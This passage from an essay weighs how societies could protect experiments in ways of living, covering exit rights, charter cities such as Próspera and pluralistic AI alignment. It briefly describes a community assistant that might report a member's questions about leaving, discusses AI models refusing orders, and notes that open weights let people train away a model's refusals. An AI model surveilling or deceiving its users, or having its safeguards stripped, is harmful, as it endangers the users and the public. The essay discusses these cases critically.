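The long reflection could also leave people with less to reflect on. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that restricting physical progress for so long could damage people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill suggests that the process might not take much calendar time, because AI could do so much thinking so quickly. AI could speed up the arguments this way, but a child would still take about eighteen years to grow up in a new kind of community.

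### Screening options before people try them

Simulation and reasoning could still make lived experiments safer and less wasteful. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using simulated societies to generate hypotheses and run pre-tests, not to replace trials with people. At New Harmony, even a crude simulation might have shown that the village had too few people with the skills to run its farms and workshops, though it would have been less help in predicting whether residents would get along.

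Researchers can also use a small trial to correct a large simulation, as *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes. Suppose 10,000 simulated residents rate an arrangement at 6.0 out of 10 on average. Fifty real people try it and rate it at 5.0, while simulations of the same fifty give 5.8. The simulation is 0.8 too high for these people, so the corrected estimate for the whole population is 5.2. The accuracy of this correction depends on the trial, so if the fifty were unusually keen volunteers, 5.2 will still be too high.

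Someone also has to decide whom to simulate and what to do with the results. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that nobody should simulate a population without its participation. Otherwise a government could reject a community's plan because simulated members disliked it, without asking the real ones.

Screening can also throw out good ideas. Suppose a region has 100 designs for new communities, of which 10 would work, and can try only 10. If it picks them at random, it can expect one success. Suppose a simulation passes 80 per cent of the good designs and 30 per cent of the bad ones. It passes 35 designs, eight of them good, so trying 10 of those should produce about 2.3 successes. But the simulation rejects two good designs, probably the ones least like anything in its records, and every region that uses the same simulation will reject them too.

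The region could reserve two of its ten trials for designs the simulation rejected. Its expected successes would fall from 2.3 to about 1.9, but it might discover what the simulation gets wrong.

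## Which institutions would protect experiments, and what limits should they set?

If a region reserves two of its ten trials for unpromising designs, officials still decide which communities people may start. The alternative is a framework of common rules under which many different communities can exist side by side without needing approval first. Writers who want such a framework disagree about who should enforce its rules and how much those rules should forbid.

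### Nozick's case for filtering

In the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick names several dozen people, including Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso and Moses, and argues that clearly no single kind of life would be best for all of them. He therefore proposes a framework in which people can found, join and leave communities that pursue their own ideas of utopia, as long as nobody forces an idea on anyone else.

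Nozick contrasts designing a society, which means working out what the best one would be like and then building it, with filtering, which means starting with many candidates and discarding the bad ones. Filtering takes less knowledge, because someone can tell that a chair hurts her back without knowing how to make a better one. In Nozick's framework, people do the filtering by leaving communities they dislike. Founders can see which communities emptied and try something different. Planners are still useful, since people can choose only among communities that somebody has thought of and started.

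Nozick also expects competition to make communities treat their members fairly. If a woman adds 10 units of value to her community and gets 6 in return, another community can offer her 8 and still gain 2. But this protects people only while they have something to contribute, so someone too ill to work may get no offers.

The enforcer is a minimal state, which does little beyond protecting people against force, theft and fraud and making them keep their contracts. Communities can be far stricter than the state. Their members may agree to ban private property or pray five times a day, but Nozick would not let a government impose such rules on a whole country.

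The filter's weakness is that people stay in communities for different reasons. A community can keep its members by making them happy, but also by teaching them nothing about the outside world or ensuring that anyone who leaves will be penniless.

### Looser and tighter frameworks

Chandran Kukathas, a political theorist, wants the common authority to do even less. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he pictures a free society as a group of islands in a sea of mutual toleration. People may form any association they like and leave when they want to. The state should keep the peace between associations but not try to make them just, so it has to tolerate some that give children little schooling or refuse medical treatment.

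Scott Alexander describes a tighter arrangement in his Slate Star Codex post *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He starts from the liberal rule that people may do as they wish if they harm nobody, which is hard to apply because almost anything people do can bother their neighbours. In his fable, people who can't agree move to separate islands. A central government called UniGov taxes all the islands, stops them from attacking or polluting one another, and ensures that children know about other islands and can leave.

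William MacAskill's version, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), is a "morally exploratory world" in which societies keep their options open and keep improving their moral views. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, he wants free speech so that better ideas can spread, and "fairly free migration" so that people can leave unattractive societies. He trusts the filter less than Nozick does, because a society can win by conquering its neighbours or having more children. In a passage quoted on Overcoming Bias, he therefore suggests international norms or laws to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market.

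| Framework | Who enforces the common rules | What the rules forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick | A minimal state | Force, theft, fraud, breach of contract |
| Kukathas | A weak state that only keeps the peace | Attacks on other communities, stopping people from leaving |
| Alexander | A central government that taxes every community | War and pollution between communities, keeping children ignorant of alternatives |
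| MacAskill | Governments and international bodies, which he leaves vague | Suppressing speech, closing borders to most migrants, letting one country or set of values dominate |

MacAskill now treats all the proposals except Kukathas's as possible forms of what he calls viatopia. In his 2026 essay for Forethought, he defines viatopia as a stage at which society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. More precisely, the expected value of society's future at that stage must be at least half the value of the best feasible outcome. A society with a 60 per cent chance of the best feasible outcome and a 40 per cent chance of a worthless one would qualify.

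This definition doesn't require variety. A central planner with a 60 per cent chance of getting everything right would also qualify, unless a future reached that way can't be near-best, a possibility MacAskill allows for. Viatopia is also a temporary stage, whereas Mill wanted many ways of life to last because people differ. One reader of the essay proposed a society that never treats its answer as final, which is closer to Mill's view.

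### The freedom to leave

In chapter 4 of *On Liberty*, Mill argued for leaving the Mormons of Utah alone, provided they attacked nobody and allowed "perfect freedom of departure to those who are dissatisfied with their ways". He strongly disapproved of their polygamy, which he thought riveted "the chains of one half of the community", but he opposed stopping it by force. The Mormons had moved to a remote place to live as they wished, and he thought the women had entered their marriages as voluntarily as women entered any other kind.

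Mill knew that women's consent to polygamy meant less than it seemed to, because custom taught women everywhere that marriage was the one thing they needed. Utah's legislature gave women the vote in 1870, and some people in Washington hoped they would use it to end polygamy. They did not, and in 1887 Congress took the vote away from them in an anti-polygamy law. It remains unclear whether these women supported their way of life or saw no prospect of another.

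Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political theorist, argues in "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002) that a formal right to leave is often useless to the people who most need it. In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young and grow up believing that obedience is their duty. A woman may have no money, no idea how to live elsewhere and no way to take her children. Okin adds that a woman should not have to choose between putting up with bad treatment and losing her family and religion. The difficulty of leaving also weakens her position if she stays, because nobody has to worry that she will go.

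Kukathas replies to objections of this kind that people can be free to leave even when they would lose a great deal by leaving. He fears a state with the power to correct unjust communities more than he fears the communities. History partly supports him, since the governments of Canada and Australia took Indigenous children from their families on a scale that no commune could match, and said it was for the children's good. But a state can make leaving easier without running the community. For example, it can pay for shelters and adult schooling, or require a community to give some money to people who leave.

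The last of these would have changed the outcome of *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970). A colony of Hutterites, a Christian group that holds all property in common, expelled several members who had joined another church. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the expelled members had no claim to the colony's assets, although they had worked there for years.

Letting everyone who leaves take a full share of the property could destroy communities that own everything in common, because common property helps hold them together, as it did the kibbutzim. In a colony with 100 members and property worth 10 million, ten people who left with full shares would take 1 million. If each instead got 15,000 to cover a year's living costs, the colony would pay 150,000. That seems a reasonable price for making membership more voluntary, and members' decisions to stay would then be better evidence about life there.

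### Children who never chose

Children can't consent to the experiment they grow up in, and they may be unable to leave it later if it has taught them too little. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court heard the case of three fathers from Amish churches who had been fined $5 each for taking their children out of school after eighth grade, at 14 or 15. Wisconsin required attendance until 16. The court ruled for the fathers, reasoning that high school would endanger a way of life inseparable from their religion and that the Amish trained teenagers for farm and household work themselves.

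Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because only one of the three children had testified about her own views. He pointed out that an Amish child might want to be "a pianist or an astronaut or an oceanographer". Leaving school at 14 makes most such careers much harder, although two more years of high school would not be enough to make anyone an astronaut. People raised Amish decide as adults whether to be baptised, and the large majority join. Their decision would be better evidence that Amish life suits them if they had more schooling to fall back on.

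The ruling also does little for new ways of living. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the Amish would have lost if they had rejected modern values as Henry David Thoreau did at Walden Pond, because Thoreau's choice was philosophical and personal rather than religious. A three-hundred-year-old church could therefore get an exemption that a commune founded last year on a theory of education could not. There are reasons to be cautious about untested ways of raising children, but a rule that mainly protects centuries-old ways of living is poorly suited to protecting experiments.

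Mill's proposal in chapter 5 of *On Liberty* is better suited to the problem. He wanted the state to require education but not control how children got it, and thought that state schools should exist, if at all, as "one among many competing experiments". Public examinations would test every child on facts, and a father whose child failed without a good excuse might have to pay a fine. Under that rule, the Amish fathers could have kept their teenagers on the farm if they taught them enough to manage elsewhere. Nozick wanted children to learn what alternatives exist, but he saw that some communities would object even to this, because parents may want to keep their children from knowing about a freer life nearby.

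### Harm that reaches outsiders

A community's members can accept risks for themselves but not for everyone else. If 1,000 independent communities each have a laboratory with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of releasing a deadly pathogen, the chance of at least one release is about 1 per cent a year and 63 per cent over a century. Having more communities usually means more learning, but here it means more danger, and the outcome depends on the least careful community. Trying many ways of living and dropping those that fail can't protect people when the first failure kills people in every community.

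Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a reason to take seriously the case for shared minimum rules about dangerous technology. Kukathas's framework has the most trouble with such rules, since his state has little authority to inspect a laboratory that has not yet hurt anyone. In Alexander's archipelago, the central government could forbid the laboratory as a threat to the other islands. The rules should name particular materials and capabilities, such as machines that make DNA or AI models that can help design pathogens, because a rule against "dangerous ways of life" would let officials forbid almost anything.

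Nozick's treatment of risk could help make such rules fairer. He thinks a state may stop someone with epilepsy from driving because of the danger to others, but that the people this protects must compensate that person for the disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis. By the same reasoning, a community that has to give up its own powerful AI model deserves access to a safe one that it can adapt to its traditions.

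Communities can also harm outsiders financially. If wealthy people move to a place with low taxes, those who remain have less money to support the sick and the old. Nozick would not say this violates anyone's rights, but Alexander's central government could tax the new community. Without such a tax, a wealthy community might look successful only because its poor neighbours were paying for things its members would otherwise have to fund.

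### Does guaranteeing openness close something off?

To protect experiments for long, a framework must be hard to abolish, but one that nobody could change would itself lock in values. MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox" and says that people must lock in some institutions and ideas "to prevent a more thorough-going lock-in of values". His possible conditions for viatopia include both keeping many futures possible and making its structures hard to overturn.

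Robin Hanson replies that competition might make values converge in the long run, but that central powers strong enough to regulate competition would probably make them converge much faster. He suspects that many people want such regulation because they are sure of their own values and fear those values would lose. The proposed limit on populous countries illustrates his point about central powers, because anyone able to enforce it against India or China could also enforce many other rules.

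Eric Schliesser (2022) argues in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* that MacAskill pays too little attention to institutions and force. He notes that MacAskill tells the story of abolition mainly through moral campaigners, with little about slave revolts or war. He also finds a tension in MacAskill's case against world government. MacAskill values military rivalry between states because it encourages innovation, yet elsewhere fears that a war between great powers could end humanity. Schliesser also asks who gave MacAskill and his allies the authority to legislate for much of the future.

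These criticisms apply to every framework, because a right to leave has no effect unless somebody will stop communities from keeping people in. They don't show that all guarantees are equally dangerous. A rule that people may leave a community restricts it much less than a rule about how its members must live. The right to leave still isn't neutral, because a group that believes in binding vows could ask its members to keep them, but no court under the framework would enforce them. Mill accepted this limit when he argued that nobody should be free to sell himself into slavery.

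A society can also make a guarantee slow to change without making it permanent. In Norway, one parliament has to propose a constitutional amendment and one elected afterwards has to pass it by a two-thirds majority. Such a rule gives people time to notice that a government is dismantling their right to leave, and still lets them revise the framework if they find something wrong with it. The framework may still become permanent, because institutions tend to persist simply by working, as Barrett and Schmidt (2022) point out in *Longtermist political philosophy*. They suggest making institutions "better at getting better", partly through experiments, as one way to reform them over the long term.

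### Charter cities and their promises

A charter city is a new city with its own laws inside an existing country. The economist Paul Romer, who popularised the idea, wanted poor countries to set aside empty land where people could choose to live under better rules. MacAskill would use such cities to test almost any social system. In a passage quoted in Quillette's *The Problems with Longtermism*, he imagines "Marxist charter cities and environmentalist charter cities", and anarchist ones. His main example is Shenzhen. The Chinese government made it a special economic zone, and average income there grew 200-fold in forty years.

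Matt Johnson, who wrote the Quillette review, replies that Shenzhen prospered through familiar market reforms that had already worked in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He thinks political scientists can learn what they need by comparing existing societies, and doubts that people would vote to become subjects of an anarchist experiment. He is right about Shenzhen, which is good evidence for trying reforms in one city first but very weak evidence for a Marxist or anarchist city. But he overstates what comparison can teach, because political scientists can compare only systems that somebody has tried. And nobody has to vote for an anarchist city if all its residents move there by choice, although their choice doesn't give consent on behalf of people who already live nearby.

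Honduras shows how much trouble that can cause. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), which is hostile to the zones, recounts that Congress amended the constitution in 2011 to allow charter cities. Opponents filed more than 50 legal challenges. In October 2012, the Supreme Court struck down the law for violating national sovereignty and the form of government, which the constitution does not allow to be amended. Congress dismissed four of the judges that December. The next month it approved a new version, the zones for employment and economic development (ZEDEs, from the Spanish initials).

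The best-known ZEDE, Próspera, is on the island of Roatán. Its American developer, Honduras Próspera, offers low taxes, common law for commercial disputes and unusually flexible regulation. Clinics there have sold gene therapies that American regulators have not approved. Próspera claims it has attracted more than $120 million in American private investment and created opportunities for local people. In July 2026 it announced a biotechnology partnership with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA, according to La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026).

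Próspera has tested rules for companies much more than ways of living. Its record is some evidence that investors will put money into a place with its own rules, even when many people in the country want to close it. The record is little help in judging whether residents or neighbours live better, because most of the claims come from the developer and concern business.

### Próspera's legal position and who agreed to it

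In 2021 Hondurans elected Xiomara Castro, who had promised to abolish the zones, and Congress repealed the ZEDE law the next year. Reuters' *Honduras top court declares self-governing ZEDE zones unconstitutional* (2024) reported that the Supreme Court declared the zones' legal basis unconstitutional on 20 September 2024, although investors held 50-year concessions. The ruling applied retroactively. The developer Próspera and its co-claimants call the court "stacked" in their *Claimants’ Memorial on the Merits* (2025). Scott Alexander, who is sympathetic to charter cities, disagrees in Astral Codex Ten's *Prospera Declared Unconstitutional*. He thinks that the earlier government packed the court that approved the zones, and that Castro's party filled the later one through routine appointments.

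Cruz (2026) wrote in September, in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*, that the zones "remain legally void" under Honduran law. Próspera ZEDE still operates, and maintains that a trade agreement with the United States guarantees its legal framework for 50 years. Its developer has brought a claim against Honduras at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) puts the claim at $10.8 billion, about 90 times the investment that Próspera advertises and more than a quarter of Honduras's annual output.

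The current government has sent mixed signals. It returned Honduras to ICSID, which Castro's government had left. In July 2026 its economic development minister signed an agreement recognising Próspera as a partner in dealing with international investors, according to *Próspera*, Pineda's critical editorial for Radio Progreso (2026). But when Próspera swore in a "civil prosecutor" in September, the state attorney filed a criminal complaint accusing two men of treason and usurping public functions. Quintero (2026), in *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*, also reports that the arbitrators planned to inspect the investments in October. Próspera responded to the complaint by proposing talks, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026).

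Próspera's investors and the people who moved there agreed to its rules, but its neighbours in the village of Crawfish Rock had no vote, since the ZEDE law required a referendum only in densely populated areas. Pineda complains that Próspera now plans to promote investment on Garífuna land in La Ceiba without consulting the Garífuna, an Afro-Indigenous people. Indigenous leaders in the La Mosquitia region made the same complaint about another developer's project, according to Política Argentina's *Ciudad "autónoma" en Honduras* (2026). Hondurans' representatives approved the zones only after removing judges who had ruled against the zones, and later representatives repealed the law.

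A 50-year guarantee is a small-scale example of the lock-in paradox. Investors won't build a city that the next government can close without paying them, but a guarantee this long lets one Congress bind voters who have not been born yet. A fairer arrangement would require the neighbours' consent at the start and run for perhaps fifteen years, after which residents and neighbours would vote on whether to renew it. A government that ended it early would repay the money invested but not decades of hoped-for profits. These terms would deter some investors, so fewer charter cities would be built, but those cities would be less likely to face long legal disputes.

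### Mill's central store of experience

Even well-protected experiments teach outsiders little if nobody records what happened. American states watch one another but still often copy laws along party lines. In chapter 5 of *On Liberty*, Mill proposed that the state collect and circulate the experience "resulting from many trials", so that each experimenter could learn from the others, "instead of tolerating no experiments but its own". He also wanted power spread as widely as efficiency allowed, so his central office would have a right to know what local officials were doing, but its power over them would mostly be limited to making them obey the law.

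An office like this could keep much better records than New Lanark, where Owen wrote up the results himself and little testimony from his workers survives. A community could write down its goals and deadlines before starting, so that its founders couldn't redefine success afterwards. Researchers could interview people who had left as well as those who stayed, and keep accounts of failures. AI could translate these accounts and search far more of them than a nineteenth-century clerk could, to answer questions such as what usually goes wrong when families share childcare.

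A single store also carries risks. If everyone reads one summary, an early mistake could end a promising line of experiments, as Palmer's biopsies did for research into bacteria and ulcers. If the office ranks communities by a score, they will change how they live to raise it. The office should publish the original accounts, with names removed, and let rival groups summarise them. Mill claimed a right to know about local officials but not about private households, so communities should be able to refuse visits except where the shared safety rules require an inspection. Instead of forcing visits, the office could make reporting a condition of public money.

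### Money, computing power and exemptions

Experiments will need public money if AI does most of the work. A commune could once support itself by farming, and the communities Nozick imagined compete for members because each newcomer adds something. When machines produce nearly everything, a newcomer may add little that the others can sell, and people without savings will have no way to fund a new community themselves.

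The money should go to individuals, not to their communities. If 200 members each receive 20,000 a year and choose to pool it, the community has 4 million to spend. Anyone who leaves keeps her income, unlike the expelled Hutterites. Paying the community's leaders instead would give them power over anyone who might want to leave. The income also should not depend on how people live, because the government could then end an experiment by stopping the payments.

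New communities also need land and buildings, which an income may not cover. A lottery among plans that meet the safety rules could decide who gets grants for them. Officials could instead choose the most promising plans, but they would probably all consult the same AI, and Mill doubted that people can recognise a good idea in advance. A lottery would also provide a fair comparison group, because the people who entered and lost would be as keen on communal life as those who won. Comparing the two groups later would give much better evidence of what the community did for its members than comparing members with people who never applied.

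Access to computing power also affects who decides how a community uses AI. A community that can use AI only through a company's service has to accept that company's terms, and the company may change the community's AI adviser without warning. With its own allotment of computing power, the community could run a model it had adapted and keep the old version for as long as it liked. The shared rules on dangerous capabilities would still apply. The allotment need not match a large company's, because a village that wants help with keeping accounts and settling disputes doesn't need to train a frontier model.

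Legal exemptions should be open to people with any serious purpose, religious or not, which would require a broader rule than *Yoder*. Many exemptions could be temporary. A group that wanted to divide its property or organise its working hours in an unusual way might get a ten-year exemption, and keep it if the harms critics predicted had not appeared. No group should be exempt from laws that protect people from violence, require children to be educated, or guarantee the right to leave.

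Communities that refuse AI would also need a legal right to deal with courts, hospitals and public offices without it. A church can decide that its members should live without AI agents, but they will not be able to if they need one to see a doctor or appeal against a fine.

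## How can AI systems be designed to leave room for difference?

Most communities will probably want to use AI, and how free it leaves them to differ will depend on how developers train it and who may change it. Pluralistic alignment means building AI systems to serve people with differing values instead of following one averaged set. It responds to the usual practice of training chatbots on people's ratings, which treats disagreement between raters as noise.

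### Three kinds of pluralism

*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a language model to be pluralistic. Suppose again that we ask a hundred people how to spend a free week, and 40 choose a beach and 10 a monastery.

With *Overton pluralism*, the model shows every user the whole range of reasonable answers, including the beach and the monastery. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. With *steerable pluralism*, the model answers from an outlook that a user or an institution has chosen, so someone who asks for a devout Catholic's advice may hear about the monastery. With *distributional pluralism*, the model gives each answer as often as a particular population would, so it suggests the monastery to one user in ten.

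| Kind | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Advice on disputed questions | Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable |
| Steerable | Assistants for people who know what outlook they want | Can reduce an outlook to a stereotype |
| Distributional | Simulating or surveying a population | Rare views stay rare, even if they are good |

All three kinds of model work better for established ways of life than for new ones. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if large parts of the population would agree with it. A way of life that nobody has tried may meet neither condition, so an Overton model could leave it out. A model that matched Americans' views would rarely recommend joining a commune, because few Americans would. A steerable model could present a new commune's ideas if the founders described them well, but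 only to people who already knew to ask.

Steering can also favour the official version of a tradition over its dissenters. Lehrer (2025), in *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System*, praises Magisterium AI, an assistant trained on Catholic teaching, for staying within firm limits, but notes that it leans towards doctrinal conservatism even on questions that divide the Church. A Catholic would learn less about disagreements among Catholics from it than from her parish.

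### Letting people see other answers

Developers can't learn that some users want a different kind of answer if those users never see one. Someone who writes that she is struggling with a loss might prefer a reply that draws on her faith, but if she sees only secular replies, her choice among them won't reveal this.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests from a set of 60 and chose one of four replies to each. For most requests, the researchers had prepared one reply at each end of a scale of values, such as traditional to secular, and one balanced reply. The fourth came from an ordinary chatbot. People's preferences varied widely within every country.

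The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, all 21 leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and the range of their replies included only 41 per cent of people's preferences. Making the models choose their words more randomly did not reliably help. When a model wrote four replies at a high level of randomness, at least one was traditional only 15 per cent of the time, on average.

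Asking one model to write four replies at once that represented "diverse values" worked much better. The share of these sets with a traditional reply rose to 60 per cent, and the share with a reply that put economic and physical security first rose from 30 to 53 per cent. Models trained on choices between such replies learned all four tested values better than models trained on the usual data. One model prompted this way provided better training data than 21 models sampled in the ordinary way. The models could evidently produce the missing answers but did not do so by default.

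Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons made by people in the same five countries. It gives developers much better information about what different users want. But a company that averaged all the comparisons could still give everyone the same reply. The dataset also records preferences people already have, so it will do more to help a chatbot serve a traditional Brazilian than to help anyone think of a new way of life.

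### Rewarding a model for being different

Developers can also reward variety directly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, do this with a method called DARLING. The model writes several answers to the same request, and a second model judges which of them mean the same thing. Each answer then earns

*reward = quality × share of the other answers that differ from it*

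Suppose the model writes four answers about the free week. Three recommend the beach and have a quality score of 0.7, while one recommends the monastery and scores 0.5. Ordinary training would favour the beach. DARLING multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it. Each beach answer differs from only one of the other three, so it scores 0.7 × 1/3, or about 0.23. The monastery answer differs from all three and keeps its full 0.5, so the training makes it more common.

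The bonus shrinks as the model gives the monastery answer more often. If these were the only two answers and nothing else constrained the model, they would earn equal rewards once the monastery made up about 42 per cent of answers. Only 10 per cent of people chose it, so DARLING gives unusual answers a larger share than their popularity would, rather than making a model match a population.

Li and colleagues trained two sizes of the Llama model and compared DARLING with ordinary training. They counted how many different answers each model gave to the same request, and had GPT-4o judge the quality of the models' answers on a standard test.

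| | Different answers, small model | Different answers, large model | Win rate, small model | Win rate, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5.28 | 2.95 | 31.9% | 44.6% |
| Ordinary training | 2.08 | 2.31 | 48.7% | 73.3% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 4.26 | 55.2% | 80.4% |

This is strong evidence that developers can get variety without giving up quality. But the answers may differ in ways that matter little for how people live. When asked four times where to shop for a leather wallet, the large model originally said Amazon every time. After DARLING, it named Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice.

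DARLING multiplies the two scores, so an answer that scores very low on quality gets almost no reward, however rare it is. If the quality model gave 0.05 to advice to take monastic vows, the reward for that advice could never exceed 0.05. A user who asks once also sees only one answer. The method could therefore keep choices varied across a population, which matters for learning from one another, without showing any single person the alternatives.

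### Four principles and a hard case

Better training still leaves one company deciding how its model should treat everyone. Leibo and colleagues, who doubt that people would ever converge on one set of values, propose four principles for sharing out those decisions:

- *Context.* An assistant should know enough about its setting to behave suitably there. A joke that is fine from a comedy-writing assistant may be out of place from technical support, and a model that can't tell where it is has to be bland everywhere.
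- *Community customisation.* Communities should be able to shape the norms of the AI they use, "while respecting broader societal constraints".
- *Continual adaptation.* Systems should keep learning from people's approval and disapproval as norms change.
- *Many centres of governance.* Users, app developers, platforms and regulators should each have a defined role. The company that supplies the underlying model would keep basic safety rules in place, and others would adapt the rest.

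Suppose a religious community of 500 people wants its assistant to discourage members from leaving. One member has begun asking it about rents in the city. An assistant that knows her context could tell her about groups that help people leave, or it could alert the elders. Leibo and colleagues recognise that an assistant needs personal data to understand context and call for strong privacy protections, but the elders may think they have a right to know when members ask such questions.

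Community customisation would let the elders decide, unless the freedom to leave is one of the "broader societal constraints". Adaptation could make matters worse, because if the members who most resent the pressure leave and stop giving feedback, the assistant will learn mainly from those who accept it. With many centres of governance, the elders, the company and a regulator all have some authority, but somebody still has to decide whose rule applies when they conflict.

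A right of exit should settle the matter. The assistant could argue for staying, as the elders themselves may, but it should say whose view it is giving. It should not lie about life outside, report the member's questions to anyone, or hide that independent help exists. Disclosure matters because people often can't tell when a chatbot is set up to persuade them, as the experiment on moral judgments showed. Adults should also be able to consult a different assistant, although this would weaken communities that depend on keeping outside advice away.

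### A market in values

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. This goal makes pluralism more urgent, because a company that trained one idea of the good life into its model would press that idea on millions of people. They think any attempt to define the good life centrally ends in paternalism or authoritarianism, and they contrast their approach with Chinese law, which requires AI systems to align with "core socialist values".

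Designers could separate a model's abilities from its values. A large company would supply the model, and other organisations would offer "middleware" that sets how it behaves. For example, a parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. In a design called Modular Pluralism, small models that represent particular communities work alongside a general model, and developers can add a new community's model without retraining the general one. A new commune could then have its own assistant without paying to build a whole AI system.

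Laukkonen and colleagues accept that some people will want an AI to hold them to their long-term goals, and they distinguish guidance a person has agreed to from guidance somebody else imposes. The member asking about rents may have told the assistant at twenty to help her keep her vows. That gives the assistant good reason to remind her of them at thirty, but not to obstruct her.

The proposal also relies on groups being free to "fork and exit", which means copying a shared set of values, changing it and leaving to follow their own version. This protects a minority that can leave together and has someone to maintain its version, but a lone dissenter needs a different protection because she can't fork a community on her own.

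### Who decides what counts?

In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) objects that a model can produce many different answers while the people it affects have no authority over it. He distinguishes pluralism in a system's outputs from pluralism in the procedures for deciding its categories, evidence and how it changes.

One project trained an image generator to design inclusive public spaces. Participants, including 30 community organisations, came up with 634 concepts, which the project reduced to six criteria, such as comfort and safety. People then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images. People chose the trained model's images more often than the original model's, but the training turned the judgments into majority votes. Many comparisons had ended in a neutral verdict, perhaps because an image couldn't show what mattered or because people disagreed about it.

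Another project used photographs to predict how inclusive streets were. Participants had linked inclusion to acceptance and belonging, which a camera can't record, so the model could give streets high scores for looking attractive. Judging a village with a four-day week by its income would be a similar mistake. Letting residents choose between several AI recommendations would help them little if all the recommendations were based on the wrong measure.

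Mushkani's evidence comes from three of his own related projects, which he offers as illustrations, not as proof that his remedy works. His distinction is still useful for judging public consultations. Laukkonen and colleagues describe how about a thousand people helped draft principles for a version of Anthropic's model, which then showed less social bias and performed equally well on standard tests. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide and changed some of its rules to fit their views, but rejected other proposals, including custom political content, as too risky. The public had a voice, but OpenAI made the final decisions. A company may have good reasons to refuse a request, but people who have only a voice can't make it explain its refusal or reconsider.

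### What Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules say

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Under it, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives, which would cover most experiments in living. If someone plans something legal but very dangerous, Claude may express concern but should accept that the choice is theirs.

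Because Claude talks to so many people, the constitution also asks it to be wary of promoting its own views and to avoid contributing to a "homogenization of views" across society. It also recommends imagining that 1,000 different people have sent the same message and finding the best response to all of them. This is a sensible way to decide whether to explain which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. But if people ask whether to leave their village, a single response could push all 1,000 the same way unless it set out several options.

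OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The October 2026 version rests on five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, so a user who wants to live in an unusual way should get help doing so.

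But under the new version, models should also follow relevant social norms by default. This is harmless if it means being polite at a funeral. For someone trying to depart from custom, it matters a great deal whether the relevant norms are her own, her community's or the wider society's.

The community that wants to keep its members is a test case for both sets of rules. Anthropic lets organisations that build on Claude restrict the topics Claude will discuss, but not make it deceive users in ways that could harm them. The elders could probably have Claude decline to discuss leaving, but not have it falsely tell members that nobody outside would employ them. Under OpenAI's rules, users direct the model within limits set by OpenAI and the developer of the application. The elders would be the developer, so the member would depend on OpenAI's limits and on the model's default of supporting her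 agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version of OpenAI's rules much like the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases such as this.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the *California Law Review*, notes that Anthropic's constitution lets Claude refuse some orders, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This could restore some of the protection against concentrated power that automated police and armies would remove. But the constitution covers only Anthropic's mainstream, general-access models. The article points out that this excludes the version supplied to the US Department of Defense, where such a refusal might matter most. In February 2026, Anthropic did refuse the department's demand to use Claude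 for "all lawful purposes", and one of its conditions was no fully autonomous weapons. The restraint in that dispute came from the company's decision rather than from its published rules.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates the October version, presents public feedback as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped. That is a worthwhile aim, but feedback gives the public little control if the company can ignore it. Published rules let outsiders notice when a company changes its mind but don't stop it from doing so.

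### Models that communities can run themselves

An open-weight model gives a community more security because anyone can download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A community with enough computing power can adapt the model and keep its own copy. Laukkonen and colleagues expect most experiments with different values to happen on such models.

Lehrer also favors differing models because a flaw could spread through billions of AI systems if they all shared the same assumptions. Differences between models would limit that spread. He compares open models to Linux, the free software that underlies Android phones, and wants regulators to avoid rules that would leave one firm or state in charge of AI's morality.

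The main objection to releasing a model's weights is misuse. People who have the weights can train away the model's refusals, and the developer can't recall the weights. If a million people download a model and one in 100,000 of them wants to cause mass harm, ten such people will be able to remove its safeguards. Lehrer's firebreaks don't help much, because a thousand well-behaved models can't necessarily undo the harm if one altered model helps somebody release a pathogen.

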